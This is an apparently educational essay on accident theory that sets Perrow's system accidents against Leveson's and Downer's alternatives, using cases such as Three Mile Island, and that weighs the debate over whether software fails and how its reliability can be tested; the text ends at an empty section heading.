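# System Accidents and Component Failures: The 737 MAX, the Uber Crash in Tempe and Knight Capital

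## Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents

A system accident, also called a normal accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), the American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished it from a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers had foreseen. The distinction affects both blame and repair. When a part fails in a foreseeable way, someone could have built it better, checked it more often or guarded against its loss, but there may be no such person when the accident comes from an interaction nobody anticipated.

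Three disasters involving automation test the distinction. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people in total. On both flights a control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, began using new trading software while one of its servers still held old code. In about 45 minutes the firm sent a huge number of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million.

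### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It began when a small amount of water leaked through a faulty check valve into the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater, and the normal supply of water to the steam generators stopped. The backup supply could not take over at once because someone had left two of its valves closed after a routine test. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. The plant had added this indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it registered only whether a signal to close had been sent, not the valve's actual position.

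The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer (the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling system), and no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. They had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency injection of water, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), three of which had happened before. The crew could easily have handled any one of the four, but the combination defeated them.

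Babcock and Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the accident on one failed piece of equipment and on operators who then did not follow procedure. A presidential commission spread the blame more widely but still called the operators' actions the major cause. Perrow rejected both explanations in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came closer to his view, tracing the operators' errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training. Perrow also pointed out that a company would resist calling an accident a system accident, because that would mean admitting liability and the certainty of another disaster at some unknown time.

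Yet Three Mile Island, the founding case, does not fit the definition neatly. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection of water. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment, but the memo was still circulating inside the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately written about much the same sequence of events. Perrow replies that such documents look like warnings only in hindsight, because utilities filed about 2,000 event reports a year and several of the manufacturer's own experts feared that continued injection would do harm. This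 is a strong reply, but it changes the meaning of "anticipated", since some people had foreseen much of the interaction and their knowledge never reached the control room. Anyone who applies the distinction to another accident has to decide who must have foreseen an interaction for it to count as anticipated.

In the 1984 book, Perrow extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, shipping, dams, mines, spaceflight and nuclear weapons. The 1999 edition added an afterword on later disasters and a postscript on the year 2000 computer problem.

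### Components, incidents and accidents

The book opens with a more ordinary mishap, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* also retells. You have an important job interview, but a glass coffee pot left on the heat has cracked, and you lose time making coffee another way. In your hurry you lock your car keys and house keys inside. You normally keep a spare, but you have lent it to a friend. Your neighbour's car has a dead generator. The buses are on strike, which has also made taxis unavailable, so you miss the interview.

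None of these failures amounts to much, and most had a backup: the spare key for the lost keys, the neighbour's car for your own, the bus for the neighbour's car. Perrow asks what caused the missed interview and declines to name any single item on the list. Failures of this sort are to be expected, he argues, and people guard against them with exactly such backups. He puts the cause in the way the morning's events were able to interact, and in their tight coupling. Coffee and a loaned key ordinarily have nothing to do with each other. That morning they did, and you could not have known it beforehand. (You could, of course, have got up an hour earlier. Slack is sometimes a matter of choice, a point that Perrow's domestic example rather plays down.)

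Perrow uses the word "component" broadly, to cover six categories with the acronym DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. In the example, the dead generator falls under equipment, the strike under environment, and the door that locks with the keys still inside under design. Like a broken device, a badly written checklist or a tired operator counts as a component failure.

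In addition to distinguishing component failures from system accidents, Perrow separates incidents from accidents by how far the damage spreads. An incident is a local failure, or one that a shutdown or other remedy contains before the system as a whole suffers. An accident spreads and damages the system. The podcast Talking About Organizations defines an accident more narrowly, as damage that leaves the system unusable. That definition fits a melted reactor but would exclude accidents that halt a plant for a month. By either definition, the 1977 event at Davis-Besse looks like an incident, since the core survived, and Three Mile Island was an accident.

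### Interactive complexity

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. One of Perrow's examples, quoted in the online review *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, took place on an airliner at 35,000 feet over Iowa. A bundle of wires had chafed, which would normally have caused a short circuit and a blown fuse. But the chafing was behind a coffee maker, and one wire shorted to it, which sent a far larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker that should have tripped did not, although it worked in later tests. Some of the wires ran to the cockpit, so warning lights did not come on. The crew could not dump fuel and landed 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps, reverse thrust or antiskid protection. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft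 ran off the end of the runway, but the passengers and crew got out.

The coffee maker had no function in flying the aircraft, but it mattered because of where it stood. Proximity is one of several features that *Accidents, Normal* associates with complex systems. Others are common-mode connections (one part serves several others, so its failure affects them all), feedback loops, and indirect information, where operators must infer a condition they cannot observe, as with the indicator at Three Mile Island.

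The opposite of a complex interaction is a linear one, which occurs in the expected order of production or is at least plain to see. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is not part of the production plan, but the crane operator can see what will happen. Perrow counts this as a visible interaction, which people can defend against. Interactions that designers intended can also be complex in his sense if they occur so rarely that designers or operators forget about them, because they are then unfamiliar to the person facing them.

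Complexity in Perrow's sense is a matter of degree and has little to do with sophistication. Most interactions in any system are linear, even in a nuclear plant, and an F-16 factory is a linear system even though its product is hard to make. Adding safety equipment can make a system more complex, because each new device adds connections. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a recently installed safety device.

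### Tight coupling

Complex interactions do limited harm if people have time to work out what is going on, but tight coupling takes that time away. Perrow borrows the term from mechanics, where he says it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Designers have to build in buffers and substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often find them on the spot.

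The reactor at Three Mile Island shows that the tightness of coupling can be measured and is partly the manufacturer's choice. In the Babcock and Wilcox design, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, which Perrow compares with 15 minutes in one competing design and 30 in another. Its operators therefore had much less time to think. The tighter design was also commercially attractive, because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, the manufacturer gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

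Even tightly coupled systems leave a little room for improvisation. At Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps to circulate coolant, although neither was designed to cool a core. One failed quickly under the radiation, and the other ran for days.

### The chart of industries

Perrow treats interactive complexity and coupling as independent properties and plots industries on a chart of both. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. The risk of system accidents is highest in the upper right, where failures can combine unexpectedly and nobody has time to sort them out.

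| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams; some continuous processing, such as drugs and bread | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, mining (only slightly complex) |

Aircraft are in the dangerous quarter of the chart, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Air traffic control, labeled "airways", is nearer the middle because, according to *Normal Accidents*, better organization and technical fixes had reduced both its complexity and its coupling. Rules on separation and narrow routes put more space between aircraft, so a mistake in one place was less likely to cause trouble in another. A system's position on the chart can therefore change. Perrow did not consider air travel as a whole safe from system accidents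 because of these improvements, and *Accidents, Normal* still lists the air transport system, with its weather information and airfields, as complex and tightly coupled.

Dams are tightly coupled but linear. When part of a dam gives way, no one can isolate it, and other parts fail in turn. The engineers may be unable to stop the collapse, but they understand it. A university is the reverse, with many unexpected interactions but enough slack to absorb them. Another teacher can take a class, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

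Perrow placed whole industries on the chart, using judgement rather than a formula, which limits what the chart can show about a single event. For example, an aircraft can crash because one part broke. Of the three automation disasters, only the 737 MAX crashes belong to a category on the original chart, which has no entry for road vehicles. Perrow's 2001 list of complex and tightly coupled systems includes banking and financial systems, and he suggested global financial markets and software failures as recent additions to the risky ones.

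### Whether anyone anticipated the interaction

A component failure accident can involve any number of failures, provided they follow one another in a way that the designers anticipated, as the parts of a collapsing dam do. The number of failures therefore does not distinguish it from a system accident. Perrow also classes the contamination of Seveso in Italy as a component failure accident. A chemical reactor there exploded, and a safety device protected the plant by venting dioxin through a stack, and it drifted over the neighbouring community. Several things went wrong, but the company knew about the dioxin and its danger.

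The fire on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was a system accident. On the Mississippi, the ship grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to open next to the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and flowed faster, until it reached a seal around a shaft and leaked into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, which a spark ignited. The crew had felt only a slight jar, and they fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later, a trained fire team opened a door, encountered a series of explosions and withdrew from that part of the ship, believing it was full of explosive gas. The explosions came from three nearly empty gas tanks, stored behind the door, that had burst in the heat.

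Somebody designed that seal and somebody chose that storage place. Since Perrow counts design as a component, a determined investigator could relabel almost any interaction as a design failure. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the theory, raises a similar point when it observes that the interface between two parts is itself properly a part. Perrow's treatment of the gas tanks suggests an answer. He calls the storage place sensible and doubts that a rule against it would have made the ship safer, because no one could know where the next fire would start. On this reading, a change that would have prevented the accident is evidence of a design failure only if there was a reason to make it beforehand.

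Perrow's 1984 definition requires both multiple failures and a lack of foresight. Some later accounts are looser. HiddenCove, for instance, accepts a correctly functioning component in place of one of the failures. That is a reasonable extension, but it goes beyond Perrow's definition.

### What "normal" means, and how rare system accidents are

Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, however rarely they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. Many readers have misunderstood the word to mean that he expected such accidents often. He did sometimes forecast frequencies, but separately from his use of the word. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and, projecting from that record, expected about sixteen more in the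 next five years.

Perrow thought system accidents made up a small share of all accidents. *Accidents, Normal* describes them as rare and component failure accidents as "vastly more frequent", without giving a percentage. Among the systems he studied, accidents in mines, factories and dams were typically preventable component failures. System accidents occurred in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and ships, but even in nuclear plants they were the minority. Perrow did not class the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, although all four followed his 1984 book and any of them might have been cited to support it. He had come to describe the typical system accident as one in which no one did anything seriously wrong, but he found large mistakes by designers, managers and workers in all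 four cases and judged them clearly avoidable.

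## How to tell a system accident from other accidents

Perrow refused to class Chernobyl and Bhopal as system accidents because of how the people in charge had behaved, a condition that his 1984 definition does not mention. He later stated it openly. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, describes a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and two or more failures nevertheless interact unexpectedly and bring the system down. Together with the earlier definition, the essay gives four questions to ask about any accident:

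1. Did more than one part fail, and did the parts fail independently?
2. Did anyone anticipate the interaction, or could someone have done so with the methods of the time?
3. Could the operators understand events soon enough to stop them?
4. Were those responsible trying hard to be safe?

This list combines conditions from different texts by Perrow, who did not draw it up himself. An accident that meets all the conditions gets the answers yes, no, no and yes.

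### Applying the four questions

One mistake can disable several parts, so an investigator cannot just count the parts that failed. In the 1980s a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the newly installed oil plugs. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the flight as an example of a common cause that defeats backups. The same omission explains all three engine failures, so they were not independent. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the stuck relief valve had nothing to do with the backup valves that someone had left closed, so those count as two failures.

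Anticipation is harder to judge. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that, by Perrow's definitions, only anticipation separates a system accident from a component failure accident. The clearest evidence that an interaction was anticipated is a document from before the accident that describes it. Without one, the investigator has to ask whether a competent analysis would have found the interaction, and the answer can depend on the method of analysis.

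In a 2022 study that MIT lists among its safety publications, two teams of experts analyzed the same real system without knowing that its flaws had already caused harm. One team used HAZOP, the standard hazard study in the process industries. The other used STPA, a newer method that examines how the parts of a system control one another. Only the STPA team recommended changes that would have prevented the real events. One of the study's four authors, John Thomas, helped develop STPA, so the result needs confirmation by people with no stake in it. Still, it suggests that one method can miss an interaction that another method available at the same time would find.

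Designers can also guard against an outcome without predicting its cause. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder does not need to know every way a ship can sink before fitting lifeboats. A company may therefore deserve blame for a missing safeguard even if nobody could have foreseen the interaction that made it necessary.

In Perrow's account of a system accident, operators can neither understand the interaction nor step in in time to stop it. Sometimes, though, an operator can take a safe action without knowing what is happening. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and doing so is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. The same action can be dangerous at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues describe near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway.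 An investigator should therefore ask whether the operators knew of an action that would have been safe whatever the cause.

Perrow's main example of people who did not try hard to be safe is TEPCO, the utility that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, where an earthquake and tsunami caused a disaster in 2011. Twenty months later, the company admitted it had ignored warnings about both dangers, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow accepts that complexity and tight coupling contributed, but he blames management. He explains the 2008 financial crisis much the same way. Firms had ignored years of warnings, some from their own risk assessors, because the new financial products were so profitable.

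Read literally, the word "everyone" in Perrow's condition would exclude nearly every accident. Organizations constantly balance safety against cost and output, and ordinary economizing can use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen on this point and applies it to Bhopal, where cost cutting had reduced refrigeration, maintenance and staff, and a similar but less serious leak had occurred the year before. It is more useful to treat Perrow's condition as unmet if people with authority over the system knew of a specific danger or rule and disregarded it, as TEPCO's managers admitted they had.

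If an accident counts as a system accident only when those responsible were careful, a company cannot use the label to prove that it was careful, because someone has to examine its conduct before the label can be applied. Even Three Mile Island may not qualify, because of the warning memo that never left Babcock and Wilcox.

### Leveson: accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that an accident need not involve any failure. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they generated a spurious signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered every way in which the legs and the engine-control software could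 affect each other.

This is a component interaction accident. John Thomas explains in the abstract of his 2013 dissertation that such accidents can occur even when a system operates exactly as designed. In her 2004 paper, Leveson still used Perrow's term "system accident" for them, but unlike Perrow she excluded accidents that arise from component failures, including multiple and cascading ones. By her definition, Three Mile Island would seem to be a component failure accident. Readers who find "system accident" in the engineering literature therefore need to check whose definition the writer is using.

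Leveson's objection depends on the difference between reliability and safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that dependably produces chemicals while poisoning the people nearby is reliable but unsafe. Nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design, similarly, had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. An operator who departs from the written procedure because following it would cause an accident is unreliable by this definition, but is acting safely.

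Safety depends on context, so testing a part alone cannot establish that it is safe. Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun in *Safety-III*. Firing it in an empty desert is safe if the shooter points it away from themselves, but firing it in a crowded mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there.

The same reasoning applies to organizations. In the Zeebrugge ferry accident, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the traffic schedule. Each decision could be correct given what that person knew, but the decisions interacted badly. Leveson and colleagues, who take the analysis from Rasmussen, conclude that safety has to be managed for the system as a whole. Some decisions that lead to such an accident may still deserve blame, since it may have been somebody's job to see how they fit together.

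Leveson and her colleagues accuse Perrow of confusing reliability with safety, because his definition of an accident begins with a failure. The criticism fits his wording, but he could describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a failure of design, since he counts design as a component. He would still have trouble calling the loss a system accident, because that requires a second failure.

They also note that Perrow defines an accident by damage to the system and disruption of its output, and leaves out death and injury. Under this definition, hundreds of people could die without an accident if no part of the system was damaged. Read literally, it might exclude the Tempe crash, where the harm that matters was to a pedestrian and not to the car. Leveson's definition, which counts any unplanned and unacceptable loss as an accident, is better here.

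Two of their other criticisms are less convincing because they rely on counts of all accidents, while Perrow's theory concerns only system accidents, which he considered rare even in nuclear plants. They argue that if his chart of industries were right, the complex and tightly coupled ones should have the most accidents. They point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners had a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which is lower on the chart, has a long record of danger. A footnote in Perrow's book, which they quote, provides a stronger objection. He concedes there that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some industries were partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, in which case the chart partly assumes what it is meant to explain.

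The other criticism concerns remedies. Dulac and colleagues maintain that redundancy, meaning the duplication of parts, is the only engineering solution Perrow considers, and that this explains his pessimism. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, substitute a harmless material or fit an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. These are good remedies, but the claim about Perrow is overstated. He had credited air traffic control with reducing its complexity and coupling, and his 2012 essay recommends building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. (MIT's copy of the Dulac report has a file name beginning with 2026, but its title page bears the date 2011, and Leveson's 2026 paper cites it as a 2011 research report. It is not a new revision of the 2009 article.)

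### Downer: accidents from a reasonable but false belief

On 28 April 1988 a large section of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore away in flight over Hawaii. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. Small fatigue cracks along a joint in the aircraft's skin had linked up. The designers had expected reinforcing straps to keep any tear small and let the cabin lose pressure gradually. The official investigation faulted the airline's maintenance programme for not detecting the damage.

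The sociologist John Downer uses this accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) to dispute the common assumption that a failure always implies an error someone could in principle have foreseen. He proposes a separate category, the epistemic accident, which happens because a reasonable engineering belief proves false. His argument draws on the sociology of scientific knowledge, the study of how experts come to accept claims as established. *737-Cabriolet*, a journal article making the same case, traces the assumption to the view that the facts about a technology are objective and knowable.

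Engineers have to rely on tests and models that differ from the working machine, and a belief can pass every available test and still be wrong. Downer therefore argues in his later book, *Rational Accidents*, that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessments. More effort would not necessarily remove them, because nobody can test for a problem that nobody has thought of.

Downer's category of epistemic accidents covers cases in which a single structure fails because engineers misunderstood how it would behave. Perrow's concept does not cover such cases because it requires at least two failures. Leveson's does not fit them easily either if the structure did not meet its requirements.

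It does not cover the accident of January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, broke free from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes this to a "simple and preventable" manufacturing or maintenance error. Engineers did not need new knowledge about fuselages to avoid it.

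The weak point of the concept is the word "reasonable". A manufacturer has an interest in calling its ignorance reasonable, and judgements can differ widely, as they did over the Aloha accident, which the official investigators blamed on a maintenance programme. To support Downer's label, an investigator would need to show that the tests of the time could not have exposed the false belief and that nobody had reported evidence against it. The label cannot apply to later accidents caused by the same belief, because relying on it is no longer reasonable once an accident has exposed it as false.

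### One accident under three definitions

People can agree on every event in an accident and still explain it differently. In 1995 an American Airlines 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, via a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed the letter R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for that step, including the crew's haste, the computer's display, the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. All seven are plausible, and she argues that preventing a repeat requires attention to all of them.

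The same thing happens with the three definitions in an invented example. A cable duct connects a small factory's control room to a hall full of solvent vapour. The duct is packed with foam that passes the standard test for keeping the vapour out. The control room has a fan that blows warm air outside, and a security procedure requires the night shift to keep the outside door shut. One humid night the fan starts, as it should. With the door shut, it draws replacement air through the duct. The foam lets vapour through when the air is humid, which nobody knew because the standard test uses dry air. The two operators pass out before they can work out what is wrong. The company had followed every rule and had found nothing in a hazard study that used the best method available.

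| Label | What the label is based on | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System accident | The design of the duct and the door procedure both failed, and they combined in a way nobody anticipated | Move the control room away from the hall |
| Component interaction accident | The fan, the foam and the operators all did what the company had specified | Require a separate supply of clean air for the control room |
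| Epistemic accident | Everyone trusted a test that gave the wrong answer for humid air | Change the test and recheck the foam wherever it is in use |

All three labels fit because Perrow, Leveson and Downer count different things. Perrow counts designs and procedures as components, so he can find two failures where Leveson finds none. Downer would look at the belief behind the choice of foam. The remedies are compatible, and a sensible company would consider all of them, but someone who adopted only one definition might stop at the first remedy.

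Now suppose that investigators find an email in which the foam's supplier warned the factory manager about humid air, and that the manager ignored it. Because the manager knew of the danger, the accident no longer meets Perrow's condition about trying hard to be safe, and the belief in the foam was no longer reasonable in Downer's sense. It is still a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense, because the email doesn't change what the parts did or what their requirements specified. Investigators can therefore apply Leveson's label without deciding whether anyone was at fault, but they can't apply Perrow's or Downer's with confidence until they know what the company had been told.

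## Whether software can fail as a component

Perrow counts failed parts, and Leveson asks whether each part met its requirements. Both need a way to tell when a part has failed, which is harder with a program than with a valve. Some engineers believe that software cannot fail. If they are right, an investigator should never list a program among the failed parts, and some accidents that seem to involve two failures involve only one.

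Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, dismissed as nonsense the idea that software has a "reliability" and fails as hardware does. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, developed the point for the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association. Step by step, the argument runs:

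1. Software does not wear out. A valve corrodes and a bracket cracks, but a program stays as its authors wrote it.
2. With the same inputs and the same stored data, a program always gives the same output.
3. Any harmful output therefore follows from something people wrote, either in the code or in the requirements behind it.
4. So nothing happens to a program in service that corresponds to a valve breaking. The program was right or wrong from the start.

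Daniels and Tudor point out that software is not subject to corrosion, fatigue, fungus or manufacturing variation. They would put a program's reliability at either 1 or 0. Their opponents accept much of this. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, who defend the use of statistics on software, conceded in 2016 that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur.

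Software can fail as a component if "fail" means not meeting requirements. A program can fail in this sense on its first day, or years later when it first receives an input it handles incorrectly. The conclusion that software cannot fail depends on a narrower meaning, in which a part must work before it can fail. Under that meaning, a valve that left the factory with the wrong spring and never worked would not have failed, though investigators would count it as a failed part.

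### One function, three faults

A pump fills a tank 100 centimetres deep. A sensor reports the water level once a second in whole centimetres, and a short program has to stop the pump before the tank overflows. The program's written requirement is to send the stop signal when the reading is 90 or more.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly tests for a reading equal to 90. In a slow fill the readings run 88, 89, 90, and the pump stops. In a fast fill they may run 87, 89, 91. No reading equals 90, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

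Now suppose the programmer makes no mistake, but the engineers who chose the figure of 90 did not know that the pump, at full power, keeps running for several seconds after the signal and adds another 15 centimetres. The program sends the signal as required, and the tank still overflows.

The engineers then lower the figure to 80, which leaves enough room, and the programmer codes it correctly. But a technician loads the program into the controller of a neighbouring tank that is only 70 centimetres deep. That tank overflows before any reading reaches 80.

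| Fault | Did the program meet its written requirement? | Failed component in Perrow's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coded wrongly ("equal to 90") | No | Design |
| Specified wrongly (90 is too high) | Yes | Design |
| Correct, but in the wrong tank | Yes, for the tank it was written for | Procedures or operators |

Perrow's categories are broad enough to include all three faults as component failures. By Leveson's definition, the program itself fails only when the programmer miscodes it. None of the overflows is a system accident in Perrow's sense, because each involves a single failure.

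The mix-up between the tanks shows a gap in the argument that software does not fail. The code and the requirement were both correct, so harm can also come from where people install a program. Knight Capital's loss began with a fault of this kind, because one server still held old code.

The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight is a mixed case. Daniels and Tudor cite it to show that even a small change in how people use software, such as moving it from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, can have catastrophic effects. Leveson groups it with the Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which no part failed. One could call the cause a faulty requirement or a program used in the wrong rocket, with little practical difference.

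### Memory, timing and hidden inputs

The claim that the same input always gives the same output is true only if "input" covers everything that can affect the result. Daniels and Tudor themselves give the example of a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers only up to 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times in a row, and on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. To a user this looks like wear, although the fault was in the code from the start.

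Timing can also make a software failure look random. When two parts of a program run at the same time and share data, the result may depend on which of them gets to the data first. The difference may be a few millionths of a second, and it can vary with whatever else the computer is doing. In principle the same timing would produce the same error again, but an engineer may be unable to recreate that timing.

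Some inputs are unknown even to the manufacturer. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, retells an experiment in which researchers jammed GPS in part of the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working, although its manufacturer said it did not use GPS. The researchers then asked the component makers and learned that one small part relied on GPS for timing. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because the radar's manufacturer did not know about the connection.

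If radiation or a faulty chip changes a value in memory, the computer is no longer running the program its programmers wrote. Engineers can reasonably call this a hardware failure. The claim that software does not wear out then remains true, but partly because they attribute all the wear to the hardware.

### Failure at a measurable rate

The miscoded pump program goes wrong whenever a fill skips the reading of 90. If that happens in one fill out of 50, the tank overflows in 2 percent of fills. The program isn't random, but the fills vary, so its failures have a measurable rate. This is the main reply to the claim that software has no reliability to measure.

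Such a rate depends on how the program is used. The same program would never fail at a site with only slow fills. Ladkin therefore asks anyone who states a failure probability to define a trial by its starting state, input and outcome, and to describe the environment in which the trials take place. The simplest model is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials in which the probability of failure stays the same and no trial affects another, as with coin tosses.

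Daniels and Tudor object that real software seldom behaves like a coin. The program with the counter has no chance of failing on most runs and is certain to fail on one. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin replies that neither example is a Bernoulli process, so neither counts against the method. A developer who wants independent trials clears the memory before each one. If the date affects the result, a failure-free record up to today supports no conclusion about later dates. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the failure to test a proper sample of dates a textbook mistake. They think the Bernoulli model fits the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. These may have to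 act only once a year or so, so it is reasonable to treat each occasion as independent of the last.

The replies are right about the mathematics, but the examples are still a useful warning. Nobody can take a proper sample of inputs without knowing what the inputs are, and the radar's manufacturer did not know. In a message to the same mailing list, Jones (2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*) partly agreed with Daniels and Tudor. He thought a lot of the statistics in papers on software reliability was badly wrong and complained that researchers lacked the data to validate their models.

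A program can count as a component that fails, and sometimes its failure rate can be measured. Engineers can back up a valve with a second one because the two can break independently. A second copy of a program doesn't give the same protection, because both copies will go wrong together when given the same data, and for Perrow's purposes that counts as one failure.

Having different teams write the copies helps less than one would hope. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs were individually very reliable, yet several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. All the programmers worked from the same requirements, so writing separate versions could not have protected against a mistake in the requirements. Les Hatton later used the experiment's data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions would still be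 five to nine times better than one version on average.

The backup arrangement can also introduce errors. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the software that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

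Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a clean run, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which a run that good would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T.

A run of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.003 failures per hour. Regulators want the most dangerous failures on an airliner to have a probability on the order of one in a billion. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives the same number of hours for its highest safety level, and 4.6 billion for 99 percent confidence.

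Running 1,000 copies in parallel would cut the time to 342 years. Daniels and Tudor doubt that many short runs are equivalent to one long run. They are right about the program with the counter, because each copy might stop before its counter returned to zero. Ladkin sees no real difference between running a million trials on one copy and running one trial on each of a million copies, which is correct if every trial starts from the same cleared memory.

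The failure-free run also has to be of the final program, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use. If engineers find a failure and fix it, they have to restart the count of hours. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure to one that had ten failures in 10,000 hours, all since repaired. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the repaired one to show more defects in the next 10,000 hours.

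All sides accept this limit, which Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993, but they disagree about what should replace testing. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, sets objectives for how companies develop and check their programs but gives no failure rates. Daniels and Tudor argue that almost 30 years of service under this standard and its predecessor, DO-178B, show that the approach is sufficient.

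Critical aircraft computers have a good record. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* estimated that those on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a rate of about one failure per 100 million hours. But that estimate relies on hundreds of millions of hours in service, which a new design does not have. Littlewood and Strigini add that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and a vague one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems had achieved one failure per billion hours and that the standard was the reason, but they show neither.

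Testing can prove more modest claims. The main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England only had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, partly because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to support that figure at 99 percent confidence, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated it.

Even with unlimited time, if testers check the pump program only against its written requirement, the version that stops at 90 will pass every test, because it does what the requirement says.

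### How often the requirements are at fault

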